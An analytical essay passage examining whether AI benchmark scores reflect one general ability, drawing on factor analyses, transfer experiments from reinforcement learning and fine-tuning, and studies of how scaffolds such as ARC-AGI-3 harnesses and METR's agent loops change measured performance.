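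Because the two analyses share most of their data, they don't independently confirm each other. Models from one developer resemble one another for many reasons, so five Claude models at one end of the second component are much weaker evidence than five unrelated models would be. Still, the component matches what Anthropic was publicly known to be aiming for, which makes it more believable than it would be based on its borderline size alone.

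Krakauer looked for specialisation by removing the first component from scores on five tests and correlating what remained. The tests were MMLU, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer concludes that a strong general factor had obscured trade-offs between groups of abilities.

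The negative average results from removing the first component, so it is not evidence of trade-offs. All five tests had nearly equal weights in that component, so once Krakauer had removed it, each model's five leftovers had to add up to roughly zero. A model above its own average on one test must then be below it on others. For five tests with equally large leftovers, this makes the average correlation −0.25, even if the leftovers are pure noise.

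The pattern in the variation left over could be more informative. There, MATH correlated positively with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53). Krakauer interprets the pairs as reasoning and fluent execution. But the tests in the first pair are also harder than those in the second, and the two mathematics tests are in different pairs. A single ability could produce this grouping. Easy tests mostly separate weak models from middling ones, and hard tests middling models from strong ones, so scores on each test follow an S-curve as ability rises. A method that assumes straight lines would then find two groups of tests even if they all measured the same ability. This objection is weaker against the Claude component, because Epoch AI converted its scores to allow for the curve before looking for components.

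Burnham suggests a more direct check, seeing whether scores on an unusual test that developers have not trained for follow the general dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this when they adapted three psychological tests for language models. Among ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. One part was an image version of Raven's matrices, in which a test-taker works out the missing picture in a grid. Scores on that part correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09.

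The measured correlation of 0.09 is weak evidence that the general factor misses this ability. With ten models, it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning for two models that were using up their output limits on this test, and that could have changed the ranking.

### Why the percentages disagree

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Largest share | What the share refers to |
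|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% | Largest of three rotated factors |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created in 2023 or later | About 50% | First component, after filling gaps |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 62% | First component |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | General factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | Single factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | First component |
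| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | First component |

The estimates differ partly because of how they were calculated. Factor rotation is much of the reason the figure at the top of the table is low. Scaling also matters: when Kearns ran principal component analysis on the raw scores, which gives more weight to tests with a wide spread of results, the first component accounted for 73% or more of the variation, compared with 62% in the table.

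The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. Krakauer's five tests all consist of short written questions with checkable answers. Epoch AI's collection also includes video, games and computer use, so two models of the same general level can differ in more ways. Removing GPQA Diamond alone raises the first component's share of the variation in Krakauer's data from 90% to 93%. He also found that HumanEval correlated at just 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. That pair was not among the five tests, and including it would have given one factor a smaller share.

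Missing scores are another source of disagreement. Kearns dropped the 181 models with incomplete results, and Krakauer's figure of 90% comes from the 19 of 39 models with scores on all five tests. Ruan and colleagues filled in less than 1% of their scores. Epoch AI had many more gaps and filled each one with a weighted average of the five most similar models' scores.

Filling in missing scores this way could make the general factor's share too high or too low. If a model is unusually good at video for its general level but has no video score, it receives the ordinary score of its neighbours. The data then omit its unusual strength, which exaggerates the general factor. But if two models have few tests in common, the method may pick poor neighbours, and the resulting errors look like extra variation that no factor explains. Epoch AI's figure of about half is therefore less certain than a share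 calculated from a complete table would be.

The most serious difficulty is that mixing old and new models in a sample can make scores on two tests correlate even if they are unrelated among models of the same age. Suppose half the models are old and half are new. Within each group, scores on the two tests are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 points on each test, but the new models average 30 points higher on both. Across the whole sample, the scores correlate at 0.9.

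Epoch AI warns that its own correlations are affected by the range of models it compares. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from those of other tests.

A number that summarises several years of progress should capture the difference between old and new models, so a sample that mixes them is appropriate for that purpose. But such a sample can't show whether the gains share a cause.

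### Comparing models of the same date and size

A stricter test would compare models released within a few months of each other and trained with similar amounts of compute. If the models that scored higher on one benchmark still tended to score higher on the others, the common factor could not simply reflect newer or larger models being better at everything. If the correlations disappeared, one number could still describe progress over the years, but it would be little help in choosing between current models of similar size.

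Some of the analyses above hold date or size constant, but none holds both constant. Krakauer removed the effect of date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date explained from 47% of the variation on GSM8K to 72% on GPQA Diamond. After this adjustment, the average correlation among the five tests was 0.71, and all ten correlations were still positive. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. So a model that did well for its date on one test tended to do well for its date on the others.

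This is the best evidence here that the general factor reflects more than the passage of time, but it comes from only 19 models. Adjusting for release date also doesn't remove differences in model size, since developers release small and large models in the same month. And because the adjustment fits a straight line, it fully removes the effect of date only if scores rose at a steady rate.

Krakauer also divided his models into periods and analysed each separately, using four of the five tests and leaving out GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 80% among seven from the following months. It accounted for 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that the general factor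 is weakening as models specialise.

Four models are too few to support that. With random scores for four models on four tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variation on average, so 64% is close to what we would expect with no common factor. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm the second factor he sees in it. Some of the four tests were also near saturation by then, so the remaining differences between leading models were partly noise. When he instead added models in order of release and kept the earlier ones in the sample, the first component's share stayed above 90% and ended at 93%. The result therefore depends strongly on whether the sample includes both old and new models.

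Kearns's thesis also contains the closest test of the effect of model size. He fitted a curve to predict each task's scores from the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, then analysed the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. The first component's share of the variation fell from 62% to 49%, or from 11.7 tests' worth to 9.3. It was still by far the largest component, but parallel analysis now suggested six factors instead of five.

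Kearns's adjustment for parameter count doesn't remove differences in release date or training, since developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text. Some of the remaining 49% may therefore come from newer or more heavily trained models being better at everything. Errors in the scores lower this share by weakening the correlations, particularly on tasks with only 150 to 250 questions.

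Correlations between test scores shrink when the test-takers are more alike, so even a comparison of models of the same date and size would need careful interpretation. Suppose one ability determines the scores on two tests, apart from random errors with a standard deviation of 1. In a mixed sample where the ability has a standard deviation of 3, the tests correlate at 0.9. Among models of the same date and size, the ability might have a standard deviation of only 1, and the correlation would fall to 0.5 although there is still just one ability. With a large sample and five tests that correlate at 0.5, the first component would account for 60% of the variation, compared with 20% if the tests were uncorrelated. To tell a narrower range of one ability from truly separate abilities, researchers would also have to run each test several times and measure how large the random errors are.

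## Why scores on different tasks rise together

Even a perfect comparison of models of the same date and size would not establish why their scores on different tasks correlate. The scores could rise together because they depend on a single ability, which Greg Burnham of Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, or because developers improve many separate abilities side by side, which he calls the "contingent" world.

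Benchmark tables look nearly the same in both worlds. Suppose a developer releases three models in three years. In the deep world, its researchers raise the common ability each year, and scores in mathematics, programming and law all go from 30% to 50% to 70%. In the contingent world, three teams with equal budgets each work on one subject and produce the same scores. Comparing developers doesn't help much in telling the two worlds apart, because a richer company can afford better work on every subject. This may partly explain why scores in Krakauer's data stayed correlated after he adjusted them for release date.

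If the law team stopped work, law scores would keep rising in the deep world and stall in the contingent one. Developers rarely drop a subject that customers want, so researchers look for the same effect in experiments, by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. An improvement on one task caused by training on another is called transfer.

### Overlapping skills and mutual help

The older dispute over human intelligence adds two possibilities between Burnham's worlds. Spearman's common cause corresponds to the deep world. Under Thomson's account of overlapping skills, a gain on one test would carry over to another only through the skills they share. If two of his tests use 20 and 21 dice and share five, adding one point to every die in the first test raises its total by 20 points and the second test's by five. The total of a test that shared no dice with the first would not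 change.

Krakauer also cites mutualism, a 2006 model in which abilities start out separate but help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading builds vocabulary. Suppose two abilities have independent limits that vary equally between people, and each ability ends up at its own limit plus m times the level of the other. The abilities then correlate at 2m / (1 + m²). If m is 0.3, the correlation is 0.55, even though they have no common cause.

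| Explanation | Expected effect of training only on mathematics |
|---|---|
| One common ability | Every task improves |
| Overlapping skills | Other tasks improve as far as they share skills with mathematics |
| Mutualism | Other tasks improve where mathematics helps them develop |
| Entirely separate abilities | Only mathematics improves |

Krakauer tried to find evidence of a shared mechanism without an experiment. He removed the first component from the scores of two groups of models, one released up to March 2024 and the other in the following six months, and compared the remaining correlations between tests. Four of the six pairs of tests kept the same sign, which he takes as evidence of real divisions between abilities. But all four correlations were negative, as correlations tend to be once the first component is removed. The remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell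 from 0.92 to 0.13. Each group had only seven or eight models, so neither the matching signs nor this drop is reliable.

### What mathematics training does to other subjects

Most recent transfer experiments use reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate solutions that a person or a stronger model has written.

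*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and RL by training on the same mathematics problems. The researchers started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. For RL, they rewarded the model for correct answers. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on four tests of each kind.

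| Tests | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that average come to 51.0.)

One planning test accounts for most of the gain in other reasoning. The score on it rose from 10.7% to 65.4% with RL and to 68.6% with SFT. The base model may have scored low because it had not learned to answer in the required form. On the other three tests, in science, programming and health care, RL added 9.5 points on average and SFT added 0.9.

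Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 existing open models. Those tuned with RL tended to keep or improve their abilities outside mathematics, while those tuned with SFT often lost some. A likely reason is that RL trains a model on its own attempts and so changes it less. The researchers measured smaller shifts after RL in the model's internal representations and in the probabilities it gave to words. Part of RL's advantage is therefore that it preserves more of a model's existing abilities, rather than that it teaches skills that carry over to other tasks.

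In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 prompts at a time. In one run, the prompts were mathematics problems and a program checked the answers. In another, the prompts were ordinary chat requests and a reward model, which predicts human preferences, scored the responses.

| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
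|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| RL on mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| RL on chat | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |
| SFT on mathematics | 65.8 | 62.2 | 10.1 | 5.2 |

Mathematics training raised the programming score by 24.4 points, about three times as much as it raised the mathematics score. Chat training, which never used a reference answer, raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did. These results are hard to explain if improving each ability takes entirely separate work.

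The gains in mathematics and programming are easier to explain if the base model already had much of the ability and needed only a little training to use it consistently. Training on 1,000 prompts produced most of the gains, and that is very little material for learning two subjects. Better formatting can't account for the gain in mathematics, since only 1.8% of the base model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. But this analysis doesn't cover programming, where the gain was larger.

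The SFT model scored 10.1% on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its answers were probably unusable rather than wrong. SFT may have damaged the way the model answers more than its knowledge of science.

### Where transfer stops

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on more knowledge-based subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics tests but lost an average of 1.8 points on other tests. It improved at programming, so the losses came from law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. The copy trained on knowledge-based subjects improved at mathematics but got worse at the kind of question it had practised.

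The same researchers compared 18 existing RL models with the models they were trained from. Scores rose by 2.9 points on average in the subjects covered by training and fell by 3.2 points in others. However, eight of the 18 got worse even in the subjects they were trained on, so they provide little evidence about whether gains in one subject spread to others.

The choice of starting model may explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. Huan et al. and Yin et al. began with base models, while Hu et al. began with a model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate the long, step-by-step reasoning of its R1 model. If the skill that carries over between subjects is careful reasoning, a base model can gain much from practising it on mathematics, but a model that already reasons this way can gain only narrower skills. When Hu et al. repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct,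 which had not learned from R1, scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points. This result fits the explanation, but the two models also differ in size and family.

Base models' scores can fall too. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes RL on one subject at a time, again with Qwen3-4B-Base. Training on other subjects hurt scores in mathematics and science more than scores in logic and puzzles.

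Transfer is also uneven when models work as agents. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four simulated environments (an online shop, a household, a laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban) and tested it in the other three. In early experiments, scores in the other environments fell as training went on.

Similarity between two environments was a poor predictor of transfer. Training on Sokoban prepared the model for laboratory tasks better than training on household tasks did, even though household and laboratory tasks call for similar actions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much planning Sokoban requires and how much information the model has to sort through. To check the second factor, they added irrelevant details to the training environments, and performance in other environments improved. Thomson's account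 would predict this if tasks that look unrelated both require a model to pick out relevant information.

The largest model in these experiments, Kimi K2.7 Code, has a trillion parameters. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained it with RL on 1,700 programming tasks, and its scores rose on all six programming benchmarks they used. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which tests adding features to existing software. Four of the six benchmarks came out after the researchers had collected their training tasks, so this training can't have included them.

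Before training, most of the model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the checks for the requested feature. After training, the model was better at meeting every requirement and testing its own work. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it learned how to finish work but gained little new knowledge of programming.

Such a habit could be useful in accounting or law, but all six benchmarks test programming. The group's earlier work provides more direct evidence. Training a model on office tasks that involved no software engineering raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the programming tasks, so independent replication would be valuable.

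These results fit overlapping skills better than either of Burnham's worlds. Chat training improved mathematics, which would not happen if every ability took separate work. RL on mathematics did not raise scores in law and medicine, as it would if it improved one ability that governed everything. A defender of the deep view can reply that the common ability comes from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and that RL only changes how a model uses it. None of these experiments varied pretraining, so they can't settle that point.

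### Training on the test task

Developers can also raise scores by adding test-like material to a model's training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It differs from leaking the test, because a model might practise thousands of multiple-choice questions without seeing any from the benchmark. The researchers don't regard this as malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models.

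Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for differences in how much models had already trained on task-relevant data by fine-tuning every model on the same relevant data before testing it. Before this correction, newer models scored higher on MMLU than older models with the same amount of pretraining compute, but afterward the researchers found that old and new models followed the same trend. They also found that many abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size developed more gradually.

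This supports the contingent view for one part of progress, because the newer models' advantage at a given amount of compute came from better preparation for the test. If developers prepare their models for many tests at once, the scores will rise together without any new general ability. But the corrected scores still rose with compute, as expected under the deep view if more pretraining strengthens a common ability. The study predates much of the recent growth in RL, so the balance between test preparation and general ability may have changed.

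### What developers' spending implies

The research firm SemiAnalysis reportedly estimates developers' spending on human-made data in the single-digit billions of dollars. Burnham considers developers' investment in specialised data, such as simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning, stronger evidence for the contingent world than the Claude component.

A developer might still pay for direct training even when transfer is strong. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, mathematics training beat chat training by only 0.6 points on MATH500. On AIME, a harder competition, the model scored 14.3% with mathematics training and 11.7% with chat training. A company competing for customers may pay a lot for that extra improvement, even if most of the gain came from elsewhere. An outsider trying to judge the strength of transfer from spending would need to know how much each purchase improved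 the model and how well the model would have done without it.

### Testing a skill nobody has trained

Burnham proposes checking whether scores on an unusual skill that no model has trained on follow the general dimension. The result could provide more direct evidence.

However, it is hard to show that a benchmark is free of contamination. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of just 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items. The researchers searched for exact copies, then near-duplicates, then tasks with similar meaning, which they could do because they had the whole set of training tasks. Outsiders can't inspect most leading models' training data, so they don't know which skills are unusual for a model. A search for copied questions would also miss training on the test task, because it leaves no copies.

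Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. A collection of well-known unusual tests would then contain too many failures and make abilities look more separate than they are. Researchers could avoid this by choosing which skill to test before seeing any scores and publishing the result regardless. They would also have to keep the questions private, or developers could train for them.

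The test also needs many models. With 20, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The models should be of similar age, and the questions must be easy enough that the scores are not all near zero.

A low correlation in a well-run test would be strong evidence against the deep view. A high correlation would be evidence that the abilities are not entirely separate, but it would not establish the deep view, because overlapping skills could also produce it.

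### Training on everything, and what happens if the money runs short

A model with separate abilities would still be general in practice if developers trained it on so many tasks that nearly every request resembled one of them, and users might not notice the separation. The writer Steve Newman, whom Epoch AI cites, asks how far developers can get by putting "an insane number of things in distribution" in this way.

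Overlapping skills make this strategy more promising, because a developer would only have to cover the skills, not every combination of them. Suppose a new task requires five skills chosen at random. A model that has trained on 90% of all skills has a 59% chance of having practised all five, and at 99% coverage the chance rises to 95%. Closing these last gaps matters more for tasks that require more skills. For a task that requires 20, the same improvement raises the chance from 12% to 82%.

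Some tasks are hard to train on directly. Liu and colleagues say that simulated environments are costly to build, and that simulating companies' private systems may be impossible. They also found that supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning protected performance in the environments the fine-tuning covered, but performance in the others dropped significantly. Performance on a task that developers leave out may therefore fall as they add others. Conversation is also difficult to train because no program can check whether a reply is good. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, mathematics training with checked answers raised the conversation score to only about half of what chat training achieved.

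If investment slowed in the contingent world, developers would have to choose which tasks to keep funding. Programming might keep improving because customers pay for it, while less profitable fields stalled, and scores on different benchmarks would become less correlated. In the deep world, progress would also slow, but any improvement in the common ability would still improve performance in every field, including those without dedicated funding.

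If skills overlap, scores would keep rising on tasks similar to the ones developers fund, and scores on less similar tasks would fall behind. A combined index could hide this for a while, especially if most of its benchmarks tested mathematics and programming and developers kept funding both.

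## How much comes from the model and how much from tools and features added around it

Developers can raise scores through training, which changes the model itself, or by adding features around a finished model. They can give it a memory of its earlier steps, more time to reason before it answers, or tools such as a code interpreter. If most progress came from such features, a rising index would largely reflect better software around the models, and the gains might not extend beyond the tasks that suit that software.

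An analyst can separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's by comparing several models in the same scaffold and one model in several scaffolds. Both kinds of comparison exist for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026.

### Better models in the same scaffold

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a level depends on efficiency. ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result, up to a cap. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that fails the level gets zero.

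When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every model received the same short prompt and no tools, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives the next scores as 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

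The best score therefore rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, with a scaffold that gave the models very little help. Squaring the ratio of human to model actions makes the rise look more sudden than it was. A model that finished every level with 3.6 times the human number of actions would score about 8%, and cutting that to 1.26 times would raise its score to 63%.

This comparison measures everything a developer did before release, including any training on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on an earlier benchmark in the series, the model used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's jump. It considers targeted training a plausible factor and reports that independent tests suggest narrower gains. Astra's gain also looks narrower on other tests. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s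 AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, the same score as the model it replaced.

A fixed scaffold also cannot exclude features that a provider runs on its own servers, so the provider partly decides what counts as "the model". ARC Prize gives the models no tools, but *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that they could be using their own behind the API, the interface through which outsiders send requests.

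### Better scaffolds around the same model

ARC Prize ran Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. In its Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by summarising them, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize published results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

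| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, maximum in one harness and high in the other. The harnesses differ by 35.9 points when both run at maximum effort and by 80.5 points when both run at low effort. The maximum-effort run also cost less with the Provider Adapter, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 in the Standard harness.

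Longer reasoning at run time is itself an added feature, and its effect depended on the harness. Changing the amount of reasoning changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the Provider Adapter, where nearly every score was too close to the maximum to vary much. More reasoning didn't always help. Astra did better with none than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

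Memory matters so much in these games because the player learns the rules by acting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI ran this test itself and benefits from the result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

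Together these results allow a rough division of the credit. The figures are for the hidden games unless marked otherwise.

| Model | Without retained reasoning and compaction | With both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (public games: 13.3%) | Public games: 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from Sol without the features to Astra with them adds 90.8 points. If we change the model first, it adds 54.9 points and the features add 35.9. If we add the features first, we can only estimate the split, because OpenAI tested Sol with the features only on the public games, where it scored 38.3%. Those games are easier, so that score is probably too high for the hidden ones. Using it gives about 30 points for the features and about 60 for the model. The model contributes more in either order, but the split varies because the features help more when the model can make good use of the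 information it retains.

Much of the press coverage instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which attributes the whole difference to the model. TNW admits that its launch report made the same comparison.

### Scaffolds that contain human knowledge

Retained reasoning and compaction could help with almost any long task. Other scaffolds contain strategies for a particular test, and part of the score then comes from the people who wrote those strategies. ARC Prize released a deliberately extreme example, a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

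In a more realistic trial, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds while looking at only three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. In another game it scored 0% both ways. The first result is evidence that Opus 4.6 already had most of the necessary ability but didn't show it with the bare prompt. But because the scaffold helped in one game and not the other, the gain was task-specific, even though no training produced it.

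A scaffold built for one task can also work on a very different one. NVIDIA built its AVO system to optimise code for graphics chips, with a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the model when it gets stuck. With a new interface for the games, AVO completed all 183 public levels using Claude Opus 5. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference from ARC Prize's 30.2% to AVO, because the reasoning setting and the evaluation also differed. Another system, VISTA, completed the same levels with the same model in 7,542 actions, compared with AVO's 6,624, so AVO's particular design may have helped but was not essential.

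The format of the input can matter as much as memory. Banwait (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. Given the grid as raw numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With an image, it needed 12 to 24. With an image, a description of the layout and the ability to run Python code, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for a human. Banwait concludes that perception limits models more than planning does, but ran each condition only once, on one level. NVIDIA's system cleared every public level with the grid supplied only as text, so difficulty with text grids may be specific to weaker models or simpler scaffolds.

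Good scaffolds have not made small models strong on unfamiliar games. ARC Prize (2026) describes the first prize-winning entry in its ARC-AGI-3 competition as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, much like the Duke harness. According to Banwait, that entry scored 1.21% on the hidden games. His own, more elaborate system solved 143 of the 183 public levels but scored only 16.53% on the hidden ones. The competition allows one graphics processor and nine hours for all the games, which also holds these scores down.

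### Plain scaffolds and commercial products

Many programmers use models through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whose developers have put a lot of work into the scaffold. METR (2026), which evaluates AI agents, used its time-horizon tasks to test whether such products beat the plain scaffolds that researchers use.

METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, runs a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, which is more complex, copies of the model suggest and rate several possible actions before each step. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with the same model in Triframe. It then resampled the results to see how stable the rankings were. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically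 significant. METR's less thorough tests of earlier models had not found major improvements either.

The products may have been at a disadvantage because their developers designed them to work alongside a person. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though no user was there to reply. METR also thinks that small changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, could make the products moderately better. The products probably had enough tokens, the fragments of text that models process. When METR gave Claude Code four times its original token budget, the time horizon barely changed.

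These results probably differ from the large effects on ARC-AGI-3 because the comparisons had different baselines. METR's plain scaffolds already supply tools and a workable loop, so the products could only refine them. ARC Prize's Standard harness does not retain a model's earlier reasoning, which OpenAI's models have learned to rely on in training. Adding something a model needs probably helps far more than improving a scaffold that already works.

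METR doesn't hold the scaffold fixed when it measures progress over time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR staff try each new model on a small set of development tasks and choose a suitable scaffold before the main test. This makes a poorly matched scaffold less likely to hide a model's ability, but it also means that improvements in scaffolds contribute to the measured trend. That contribution is probably small, since the scaffolds METR compared made so little difference.

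### Features measured in training compute

A ten-point gain from a calculator on an arithmetic test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain from a browser on a factual one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The gain from adding a feature to a model can be measured as the compute it would take to train a model that does equally well without the feature, divided by the compute used to train the original model. In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model picked the most promising. Together they did better than a model with 175 billion parameters that answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train as the smaller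 one, so the gain was more than 26.

Most of the features surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Adapting the model to use a feature typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but running the feature could be expensive. The system that used 100 solutions made each answer about 200 times as expensive. An agent scaffold called LATS enabled GPT-3.5 to beat GPT-4 on short programming exercises, a gain of more than 10, but used about 80 times as much compute per problem.

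For some features, Davidson and colleagues had no larger model for a direct match, so they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If 200 times the compute adds 20 points and a feature adds 8, the feature is worth 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute. The method gave an implausible multiple of 1.2 million for one combination of specialised training and majority voting, in which the model submits its most common answer. A very high multiple may only mean that extra training compute barely raises scores on that test.

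The unit is also undefined for many agent scaffolds. A model without a browser can't browse the web however much compute goes into its training, so C′ doesn't exist. For Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3, C′ might exist, but finding it would require testing larger versions of Astra in the Standard harness.

Even if an estimate is sound, the feature is not equivalent to more training compute, which tends to raise scores on many tasks. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues found some fairly general features, including majority voting and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. They also suspected that combining features would bring diminishing returns. All these estimates come from other researchers' published results on models from 2023 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what features add to models today.

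### Features that become part of the model

Chain-of-thought prompting also shows how a feature added around a model can later be built into it. *ARC-AGI-3* traces the technique from research on GPT-3 outside OpenAI to internal OpenAI projects and then to the reasoning model o1. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from today's scaffolds to follow the same path. Astra already does some of the work of a memory system on its own, using a compact notation it invented to record objects, rules and unfinished plans in its notes. It scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, well above what Sol scored with retained reasoning and compaction on easier games.

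If models keep absorbing features in this way, a scaffold's advantage is temporary, and the company that built it may lose its lead with the next model release. But features still seem to matter, since Astra gained another 36 points from the Provider Adapter. Davidson and colleagues noted that some features, including chain-of-thought prompting, help larger models more than smaller ones, so better models could also make new features worthwhile.

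The opposing view is that added features reveal ability a model already has. Sol's score nearly tripled without further training, and a test in the original harness would have understated its ability. On this view, any measured score is a lower bound on the model's ability and may rise after release. Davidson and colleagues drew the same conclusion about dangerous capabilities, and suggested that developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the level of concern.

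Both arguments can be right about the same feature at different times, which is a problem for an index that records only a model's best score, as the ECI does. Suppose such an index includes ARC-AGI-3 with a slope of 4. On that benchmark alone, going from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is a gain of 0.75 units of capability. If the index uses Astra's 98.6% but keeps Sol's old score, the gain becomes 1.68 units, and the extra 0.93 comes entirely from the scaffold. For comparison, GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. Including other benchmarks would reduce the error, but it would recur wherever new models get better scaffolds than old ones did.

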